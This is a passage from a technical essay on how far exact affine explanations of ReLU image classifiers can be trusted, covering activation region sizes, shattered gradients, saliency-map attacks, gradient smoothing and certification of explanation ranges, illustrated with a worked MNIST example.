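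A path can cross more boundaries without a larger error if the jumps in slope are smaller. In a random network with one hidden layer, doubling the width roughly doubles the number of crossings on a path but shrinks each jump by a factor of √2. Because the jumps have random signs, the total change in slope stays the same. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean et al., 2017) proves that as such a layer widens, the slope as a function of the input approaches Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with many tiny steps. The region radius shrinks towards zero as the width grows, but the distance over which the slope stays roughly the same does not.

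### Larger jumps in narrow layers

Every path from input to output passes through each layer, so a unit in a narrow layer carries a larger part of the signal. With random weights, its jump is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the layer's width. Kim and Kim prove that as a random network grows, the largest jumps in its narrowest layer become far larger than those in any other layer.

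They also measured jumps in a trained MNIST network with four hidden layers. They drew lines between random images of a 4 and a 9 and recorded each change in the slope of the difference between the two class scores. The last column below is the number of flips multiplied by their average size.

| Layer | Units | Share of flips | Average jump | Share of total jump size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 31% | 2.3 | 23% |
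| 2 | 600 | 46% | 2.0 | 29% |
| 3 | 300 | 16% | 4.7 | 24% |
| 4 | 50 | 7% | 10.9 | 24% |

A flip in the last layer changes the slope about five times as much as one in the first two layers. Kim and Kim's conclusion that the last layer's boundaries matter most therefore holds for single flips, but the last layer accounts for only about a quarter of the total change in slope. Its share is 10% in the version with 100 units in that layer and 14% in the version with 150.

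They also report that flips in the last layer are more common near the decision boundary, where they make up 17% of all flips instead of 7%. An explanation for a borderline case might therefore change faster than one for a clear case. The evidence is thin, since the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 41 flips per network.

The predicted class seems to depend mainly on the gates in the last hidden layer. Kim and Kim fitted new output weights for two convolutional networks, using only the on/off states of these gates as input. Accuracy fell only from 96.4% to 96.2% on photographs of house numbers and from 88.7% to 88.3% on CIFAR-10. Many earlier gates can evidently flip without affecting the classification, although each flip still changes the explanation's coefficients.

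### Shattered gradients in deep networks

Gradients change faster across inputs in deeper networks. Balduzzi and colleagues studied random networks with a single input and 200 units per layer, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, an effect they call shattering. The slope at one point then contained almost no information about the slope at the next, 0.016 away.

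The gradient is a sum over active paths, and different paths are uncorrelated when the weights are random, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is the share of active paths they have in common. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the units in every layer and that a quarter are on for both. Half of one input's active units are then also active for the other, so each layer halves the share of paths in common. After L layers the correlation is 1/2^L, which is 0.06 for four layers and 0.00000006 for 24.

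Skip connections slow this decay. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to its input, so half of the gradient's variance bypasses the layer's gates. The correlation is then multiplied by 3/4 per layer instead of 1/2. With batch normalisation, the skip signal grows with depth while each layer's addition stays the same size, and the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the depth. In theory, scaling down the additions by a factor of ten raises the correlation for 100 layers from 0.1 to 0.7.

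These values describe pairs of unrelated inputs, for which half of all gates differ. Gradients at nearby inputs are much more strongly correlated. If a fraction p of the gates in each layer differ, the inputs share a fraction 1 − p of their active units, and the correlation is about (1 − p)^L. The table applies this formula to the earlier estimates of gate flips in a four-layer MNIST network with random weights. Cosine similarity is 1 for gradients that point in the same direction and 0 for gradients at right angles. The last column gives the length of the change in the gradient, divided by the length of the gradient.

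| Random change in every pixel | Gates that differ | Cosine similarity | Change in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.1% | 0.996 | 9% |
| One grey level up or down | 0.4% | 0.985 | 17% |
| Noise of 1% of full brightness | 0.9% | 0.96 | 27% |
| 0.2 up or down | 17% | about 0.5 | about 100% |

The third change is 470 times the median region radius, but it should leave the explanation recognisable. If there are 50 layers and 1% of the gates differ, the similarity would fall to 0.6 in a plain network and 0.78 in a residual network without batch normalisation.

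This theory holds only at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The assumption about active units also fails in deep plain networks without batch normalisation. By the 50th layer of such a network, nearly every unit is either on for all inputs or off for all inputs, so two inputs rarely activate different units. Batch normalisation makes most units switch on for about half the inputs. This uses the units better, but it also shatters the gradient in a plain network.

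### Similarity between neighbouring regions after training

Zhang and Wu measured gradient similarity in their trained MNIST networks. From each of 1,000 test images, they moved up to 0.1 in 100 random directions, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and recorded every region they entered. Changing every pixel by one grey level moves an image about that far. For each region, they computed the gradient of the difference between the two highest class scores and compared its direction with that of the gradient at the original image.

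The cosine similarity was high, which is consistent with the path-counting estimate of about 0.99 for random networks of this size. Batch normalisation lowered it slightly. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the similarity was also high, but slightly lower after training with batch normalisation or dropout.

Zhang and Wu chose directions in which the original affine function predicts no change in any class score. In 784 dimensions, almost every random direction nearly satisfies this condition, so the restriction matters little for random noise. The experiment does not show how quickly the gradient changes in the worst direction.

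Large networks depart from the linear prediction at smaller perturbations. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that, for ResNet-50, random noise about half the size of 8-bit rounding errors is typically enough for a 10% departure. ResNet-50 is much deeper than the MNIST networks and uses batch normalisation, and both could contribute.

Gamba and colleagues tested directly whether the number of regions indicates how nonlinear a network is. For each straight piece of their loops of shifted CIFAR images, they joined the outputs at the two ends with a straight line. They called the total gap between this line and the network's actual output the absolute deviation. On the path from (1, 0.8) to (0.1, 0.8) in the example network, the gap starts at the first crossing, reaches 0.3 at the second and returns to zero at the end. The gap therefore forms a triangle, and the absolute deviation is its area,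 0.03.

Across loops, the number of regions was almost unrelated to the absolute deviation, with a rank correlation between −0.15 and 0.27 depending on the network and its training data. When Gamba and colleagues replaced between 20% and 100% of the training labels with random ones, the absolute deviation rose on at least 99% of the loops. The number of regions also rose on most loops in the ResNet, but fell on nearly all of them in the VGG network.

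The two measures also diverged as width increased. Gamba and colleagues trained ResNets of different widths on data with 20% random labels. The absolute deviation peaked at the width where the network could just fit all the labels, and then fell. Beyond that width, wider networks had more regions, but the regions' affine functions were more alike.

Absolute deviation is only indirect evidence about an exact explanation, because it compares the output with a straight line between two end points, whereas the explanation extends the slope at one of them. It is also larger for a network with larger class scores, even if the relative nonlinearity is the same.

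### Replacing many affine functions with a few

If many regions have similar affine functions, a few representative functions might be enough to approximate them. Sattelberg and colleagues tested this on their four MNIST networks. For each of the ten outputs, they clustered the coefficients and constants of the affine functions at all 60,000 training images. For each test image, they computed the exact affine function, replaced it with the nearest cluster centre, and used the result to classify the image.

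| Clusters per output | Dense, one hidden layer | Small convolutional | Inception | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | 96.0% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 67.7% | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 86.4% | 96.6% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 93.8% | 96.9% | 84.6% |
| 10,000 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |

In the dense network, a single affine function per output classifies 87% of the test images correctly. The network's thousands of regions are therefore variations on one linear classifier, which fits the similarity that Zhang and Wu found in fully connected networks.

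The result for Inception is harder to interpret. One cluster per output performs no better than guessing, while ten clusters per output give 96.6% accuracy. To select a cluster, the method still needs the original network to compute the exact function. The choice of cluster may reveal the digit, for example if each cluster corresponds mainly to one class. High accuracy would then be possible even if the coefficients within a cluster varied a lot.

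A drop of a few percentage points in accuracy can also be a large relative increase in errors. Even with 10,000 clusters per output, ResNet-152 makes nearly six times as many errors as it does without clustering. MNIST is close to linearly separable, and Sattelberg and colleagues warn that this may have skewed their results.

### How far a gradient can move within eight grey levels

Lee and colleagues tested an 18-layer ResNet trained on Caltech-256 photographs. For each of 1,024 test images, they searched for the perturbation of at most 8/256 per pixel value (about eight grey levels) that most changed the gradient of the correct class's score. They used a genetic algorithm because the gradient is constant within each region, so its derivative is zero and ordinary gradient methods cannot guide the search. They also averaged the change over 8,000 random perturbations per image.

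The table gives the change in the gradient in the 1-norm, for an ordinary network and for one trained with their ROLL loss.

| Training | Median, random changes | Median, worst found | Largest, worst found | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 777 | 1,118 | 5,474 | 42 |
| ROLL | 732 | 1,047 | 3,883 | 40 |

A 1-norm of 1,118 is substantial. If every value changes by one further grey level, the effects on the class score predicted from the gradients before and after the perturbation can differ by up to 1,118/255, or about 4.4, depending on which values rise and which fall. Yet only about 4% of the perturbed images received a new label.

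Lee and colleagues did not divide these figures by the size of the original gradient, so it is unclear what fraction of the explanation changed. This also makes the networks hard to compare, because ROLL lowered the median worst-case change by 6% but its loss also penalises large gradients in the hidden units. If the output's gradient also shrank by 6%, the explanation became no more stable relative to its size. The largest changes fell by 29%, which is stronger evidence of an improvement for the most unstable images.

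Random perturbations already produced 70% of the median worst-case change. This may be because random noise of this size makes the gradient very different from the original, leaving little room for the search to increase the change. The genetic algorithm may also have missed much worse perturbations, since each image has 268,203 values to adjust.

### Attacks on saliency maps

A saliency map shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, which for a ReLU network is the exact explanation without its signs. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) designed perturbations that change this map without changing the predicted class.

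They divided each map by its total, so rescaling the gradient does not affect their results. One attack lowers the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest. Another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates importance in a chosen part of the image. To avoid the zero derivative, they replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation while searching for the perturbation, then applied that perturbation to the original network.

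They attacked SqueezeNet, an ImageNet classifier, using 512 images it classified correctly, and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In their examples, changing each pixel by at most eight grey levels moves the highlighted area from the object to features people would not consider important, while the image looks the same and keeps its label. The attacks also worked on integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients at 100 points between a reference image and the input, so averaging along a fixed path is evidently not enough to make an explanation stable.

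The example network shows why such attacks are possible. The inputs (0.61, 1.1) and (0.59, 1.1) lie on either side of the boundary of z2. Their outputs are almost equal, 4.13 and 4.04, but their gradients are (3, 9) and (6, 6), so the share of importance assigned to x1 rises from 25% to 50%. The gradient changes as soon as the input crosses a boundary, while the output changes only in proportion to the distance travelled afterwards. An attacker who crosses many boundaries can therefore accumulate changes in the gradient before the output changes much.

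Ghorbani and colleagues compared saliency maps by the rank correlation of their pixels and by the overlap between their most important pixels. Both measures ignore signs. If a flip changes a coefficient from 3 to −3, the saliency map stays the same, although the coefficient now describes the opposite effect. These measures can therefore understate how much an exact explanation has changed.

Networks that resist adversarial perturbations tend to have clearer saliency maps, in which structures from the image are visible. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) argues that this is a general property of robust networks and not just a side effect of adversarial training. It reports that other networks give a meaningful picture only when the maps of many points near the image are combined.

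The linearisation-error sum suggests that combining gradients from different regions helps because gradient jumps of opposite sign tend to cancel in an average, leaving the trend the regions share. Along a straight path, the average slope multiplied by the path's length gives the exact change in the output, however many boundaries the path crosses. For example, the slope along the path from (1, 0.8) to (0.1, 0.8) is −3, then −6, then 0. Its average is −3, which over a distance of 0.9 gives the correct total change of −2.7.

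## What a small region means for trusting an exact explanation

An exact affine explanation correctly describes the network at its input, however small the region. The size of the region limits what else a user can infer from it. Someone who offers such an explanation may be making any of three claims:

- **Reproduction:** the affine function gives the network's output at this input.
- **Prediction:** it also gives the output after a stated change to the input.
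- **Consistency:** similar inputs receive the same explanation, or nearly the same.

Checking reproduction requires comparing two numbers at a single input. Checking prediction requires evidence about the changed input, and checking consistency requires explanations for many pairs of inputs and a definition of "similar". Success on one claim is weak evidence for the others. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations differently, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation looks better.

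### Reproducing the output

The exact affine explanation reproduces the network's output at the input it explains. This follows from algebra, but it is a weak claim. At (1, 0.8) the example network outputs 2.6, and so do the constant function 2.6 and the function 2.6x1. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) define a local explanation as a region together with a simple function meant to approximate the model there. They call an explanation worthless if its region is a single point, because a constant fits perfectly there. The exact affine explanation is better than a constant only because it also holds at neighbouring inputs.

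A user who looks only at the coefficients may also miss most of what produces the output. Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023), in *SpecXAI*, trained a ReLU network to reconstruct images of rotated squares. The constant terms produced most of each reconstructed square, and the part that depends on the input only corrected the edges.

### Predicting the output after a change

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. An affine explanation passes this test within its region, but its coefficients alone don't guarantee accurate predictions outside it.

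Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a general version of this. They consider a user who knows only the class of functions the model belongs to, its prediction at one input, and the explanation of that prediction. They call the explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it has a positive probability of excluding some set of outputs that the prediction alone allowed. Gradients are not informative for differentiable functions in general, even when the gradient's size has a known limit. A similar result holds for piecewise linear functions. The proof alters the gradient in a tiny neighbourhood of the explained input without changing the output at any sampled input.

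A few extra ReLU units can do the same to the example network by adding a ridge 0.001 high and 0.0002 wide that runs past (1, 0.8). On the rising side of the ridge, the coefficient of x1 is 13 instead of 3, although no output has changed by more than 0.001. A user relying on that coefficient would expect the output to rise by 1.3 when x1 is raised by 0.1, but it rises by about 0.3.

Gradients become informative if they cannot change too fast, or if the user knows they are stable around the input. The region radius shows how far that stability extends. But the definition is easy to meet, because any neighbourhood that data can fall into counts, however small.

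### Giving similar inputs the same account

Chu and colleagues tested consistency on the same 600 images per task that they used to check exactness. They paired each image with its nearest neighbour and computed the cosine similarity between the two images' coefficients. With OpenBox, the similarity was exactly 1 for about half of the images. LIME's similarities were much lower. They sorted each method's similarities separately, so the results compare the two distributions, not the methods image by image.

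OpenBox gives a similarity of exactly 1 when both images lie in the same region, and images often shared a region in these networks of ten hidden units. The 8,000 training images occupied only 78 regions in the network for boots and bags, an average of about 100 images per region, and only 23 in the network for coats and pullovers, an average of about 350.

The tasks were also nearly linear. Logistic regression, a single linear classifier, had a test accuracy of 99.7% on boots and bags, compared with 99.9% for the network, and 83.9% on coats and pullovers, compared with 86.8%. Logistic regression uses the same coefficients for every image, so it would have a similarity of 1 for every pair. High consistency can therefore mean that a model is close to linear.

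OpenBox guarantees identical explanations only for inputs in the same region, which is a narrower guarantee than consistency. In the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, each of the 10,000 test images had its own region, so the guarantee covers no pair of test images. It covers only changes to an image that are too small to move it out of its region, such as most 32-bit rounding errors. For larger changes, consistency depends on how similar the coefficients of nearby regions are. They are similar in small MNIST networks, but attacks on ImageNet classifiers can change the saliency map drastically without visibly changing the image.

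Tiny regions also make explanations hard to audit from outside. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who sees only a sample of inputs with their predictions and explanations. The auditor needs several inputs in the same region to check whether an explanation holds there, so smaller regions require more data. None of the 50 million pairs of digits shared a region, so the chance that two random digits share one is probably below about 1 in 17 million. The auditor would then need at least 17 million digits to expect even one other digit in the region of an average image. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) gives further theoretical support for the view that such audits are hard. An auditor who has the network's weights avoids the problem by computing the region's inequalities directly from them.

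### Does exactness at one input make a network interpretable?

Druc and colleagues argue that a piecewise linear network is "effectively interpretable" around any specific input, because it is linear there and linear models are interpretable. *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) takes the same approach and uses the coefficients of the active region directly as the explanation.

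The best defence of this position is that the method needs no surrogate model or sampling scheme. On AlexNet and VGG11, Druc and colleagues found that LIME's explanations differed considerably from gradient-based ones and gave the background too much importance, even though the networks were already linear around each image. Someone who only wants to know how the network computed a particular output also does not need a large region.

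Most people who receive explanations want more than that, according to Günther and colleagues. A doctor, for example, may read the contribution of each feature as a guide to what would happen if that feature changed. This requires prediction, which exactness at a single input cannot provide. Druc and colleagues also extend the term "locally linear" to smooth activation functions by writing the function's value as a coefficient times its input, plus a constant. For the function z² at z = 3, this could give a coefficient of 3, because 3 × 3 = 9, whereas the true slope is 6. Such a coefficient reproduces the output but predicts the wrong effect for any small change. (Druc and colleagues themselves prefer to use the gradient.)

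Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) object in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that a network being linear at a point "does not mean it is locally linear". Taken literally, the objection applies only to inputs exactly on a boundary, because the network is linear within some positive radius of every other input. The objection is much stronger in practice, because outputs and gradients can change sharply within a short distance.

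They also tested whether gradients identify the pixels that matter by removing the pixels each explanation method ranked highest, retraining the network and measuring its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of bird photographs, plain gradients failed to identify the features that networks learn to use. This shows that large coefficients are a poor guide to where the useful information in an image lies. It does not refute the exact explanation, which describes how one trained network responds to small changes.

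Their alternative, the pathway gradient, keeps only the active units that contribute most to the output and freezes all others at their current values. In the example network at (1, 0.8), z2 contributes least. Freezing it at 0.7 gives

f = 6x1 + 6x2 − 8.2,

which still equals 2.6 at this input. The radius grows from 0.379 to 0.424, but the formula now describes a different model. If x2 rises by 0.1, it predicts an increase of 0.6, while the network's output rises by 0.9. Khakzar and colleagues prove that the simplified model has a positive radius, but not that this radius is larger than the original network's.

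A third view is that the region radius is too strict a test. It depends only on the nearest boundary, and even a negligible change in the coefficients there counts as a failure. Gamba and colleagues' finding that the number of regions is a poor measure of nonlinearity supports this view.

Defenders of the radius can reply that once a gate has flipped, the explanation puts no limit on the error. The narrow ridge in the earlier example could lie just beyond any boundary. A user who relies on approximate accuracy therefore needs separate evidence for it, and average accuracy can mislead. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a simple model fitted around an input matched the original model much less closely near that input than across the whole neighbourhood, because most of the sampled points were farther away, where the fit was better. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*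 (2026) warns that an explanation can be accurate on average but wrong for the inputs that its selected features single out.

The third view is right about prediction if the evidence concerns the change the user has in mind. A small radius means that the explanation is guaranteed to be exact only for small changes to the input, but its predictions for larger changes may still be good.

### Reporting the radius and bounding the error

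The simplest remedy is to report the region radius or the directional margins with the explanation. Günther and colleagues recommend adding information about stability to explanations, and *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises describing the region where a local explanation is valid and reporting how well it fits there. The explanation stays exact, but the reported range will often be too small for the user's question.

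A margin in one direction can reach further than one that holds in every direction, but two changes that are each within their margins can together leave the region. From (1, 0.8), lowering x1 by 0.6 or x2 by 0.35 alone flips no gate. Making both changes gives (0.4, 0.45), where z1 is −0.15 and its gate is off.

Another remedy is to choose a larger ball and bound the linearisation error inside it. Let R be the radius of the ball and r the region radius. Let G be the largest difference between the gradient at the original input and the gradient anywhere in the ball, measured in the dual norm. On a straight path from the original input, the error is zero up to distance r and then grows at a rate of at most G, so

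|error| ≤ G(R − r).

In the ball of radius R = 0.5 around (1, 0.8), the network's gradients are (3, 9), (6, 6) and (0, 0). The largest difference between two of them has a 2-norm of 9.49, which gives an error bound of 9.49 × (0.5 − 0.379) = 1.14. The error reaches this bound at about (0.84, 0.33), so the bound is as tight as possible here.

In a large network, finding G means accounting for every combination of gates that can occur in the ball, and faster methods can give very loose bounds. For the ResNet of Lee and colleagues, the median worst gradient change they found within 8/256 per pixel value was 1,118. Multiplying the two gives a possible error of 35 in the class score, which is probably too large to be useful, and the true worst case could be larger still. This remedy gives a wider range but introduces some error and requires much more computation.

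### Averaging gradients over noise

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input:

average of ∇f(x + u), with each entry of u drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) averages over about 50 noisy copies of the input, with the noise's standard deviation σ between 5% and 20% of the input range. On an MNIST image, 5% noise has a total length of 1.4, more than 2,000 times the median region radius, so the average combines the affine functions of many regions.

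*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that averaging gradients over noise gives the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over the same noise. This holds only if the gradients keep their signs. Averaging their absolute values, as is common for saliency maps, does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

In the example network, the inputs (0.61, 1.1) and (0.59, 1.1) lie on opposite sides of a boundary and have gradients (3, 9) and (6, 6). Averaging with σ = 0.1 changes these gradients to (4.4, 7.6) and (4.6, 7.4), which has the benefit of giving the two inputs almost the same explanation. The drawback is that neither average gives the network's response to a very small change in the input.

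Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained networks on separate halves of the data and found that smoothing with more noise made the two networks' explanations more alike, but less like the original gradients. They recommend less smoothing for debugging a particular error and more for discovering patterns in the data.

They also prove that the average gradient differs from the original gradient by at most an amount proportional to σ. This bound cannot hold for all inputs of a ReLU network. However small σ is, an input just beside a boundary has about half of its noisy copies on the other side, so the average differs from the original gradient by about half of the gradient's jump at the boundary. The bound must therefore rely on smooth activation functions.

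The noise SmoothGrad adds also creates invalid inputs, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad's maps to them. Most pixels in an MNIST image are completely black, and half of the noisy values for such a pixel fall below the valid range.

### Certifying the range of an explanation

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) studies how far from an input its explanation stays accurate enough. The user chooses a measure of accuracy and a threshold. The trust region is the largest max-norm ball around the input in which the explanation meets the threshold everywhere. For the example network at (1, 0.8), if the user accepts errors of up to 0.5, the trust region extends 0.34 in each feature, while the activation region has a max-norm radius of 0.3.

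Their algorithm needs only the model's outputs. It samples inputs from a candidate ball and compares the explanation with the model at each one. It then tries a larger ball if every sample passes, or a smaller one if any fails. One trust region can also cover many inputs, which avoids computing a new explanation for each.

The guarantee is probabilistic. If the explanation fails on a fraction q of the sampled volume, the probability that Q uniform samples all miss the failures is about e^(−qQ). With 1,000 samples, that probability is 0.005% when q is 1%, but 99.9% when q is one in a million.

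Failures can easily be that rare in high dimensions. Suppose an explanation of a 784-pixel image fails beyond a flat boundary whose gradient has independent, normally distributed entries, and the worst change in the ball reaches ten times as far as this boundary. A uniform sample has about a 0.005% chance of crossing the boundary, so 1,000 samples have only about a 5% chance of including a failure. Dhurandhar and colleagues also propose an adaptive strategy that samples more heavily where the explanation fits worst, which should help. Even so, such a certificate is better suited to random changes than to deliberately chosen ones.

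*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes certifying both how faithful an explanation is and how much it changes between nearby inputs. It measures this instability as the change in the explanation divided by the distance between the inputs. The method uses conformal prediction, which uses sample cases to set a limit that similar future cases will stay within at a chosen rate.

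For the exact coefficients of a ReLU network, this ratio has no upper limit. The two inputs on either side of the boundary above are 0.02 apart and give a ratio of 212. If they were 100 times closer, the ratio would be 100 times larger. The certificate therefore depends on how far apart the sampled neighbours are, so users need to know that distance to interpret it.

### A worked case: one pixel changes by 10 grey levels

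Suppose a user of the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues asks what happens to a class score if one pixel becomes 10 grey levels brighter, a change of 0.039. The following checks would justify using the affine map:

1. **Specify the change.** The new pixel value must be valid, and the calculation must use the network's own input scale. Normalisation turns 0.039 into 0.127 for this network. The question must also concern a class score, because probabilities are not affine in the input even within one region.
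2. **Compare the activation patterns.** Run the network on the original and the changed image. If the patterns match, the affine map is exact for both images and for every brightness in between. For a black pixel, the angle formula for random weights gives an average of 1.6 gate flips, so the patterns would match about 20% of the time. If boundaries are three times as sparse after training, this rises to about 60%.
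3. **If the patterns differ, measure the error.** Follow the change from one boundary to the next and compare the affine prediction with the network's output at each crossing and at the end. The error is piecewise linear along this path, so its largest absolute value occurs at one of these points. Whether it is acceptable depends on the decision at stake, for example on the gap between the two highest class scores.
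4. **Compare the coefficients too, if the user will rely on them.** The predicted score can be right even when the sensitivities have changed.

An exact explanation holds for a change of 10 grey levels in any single pixel only if the region's 1-norm radius is at least 0.039. If the 1-norm radii follow an exponential distribution, as the 2-norm radii seem to, only about 0.6% of test images meet this condition. In the ROLL network with the same accuracy, more than half do. If two pixels change together, the user has to repeat the checks for the combined change.

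The second check already requires running the network on the changed image, which gives the new score directly, so the user doesn't need the affine map to find that score. The map is useful for explaining how the score depends on the pixel and for predicting the effect of other changes within the same region without running the network again.
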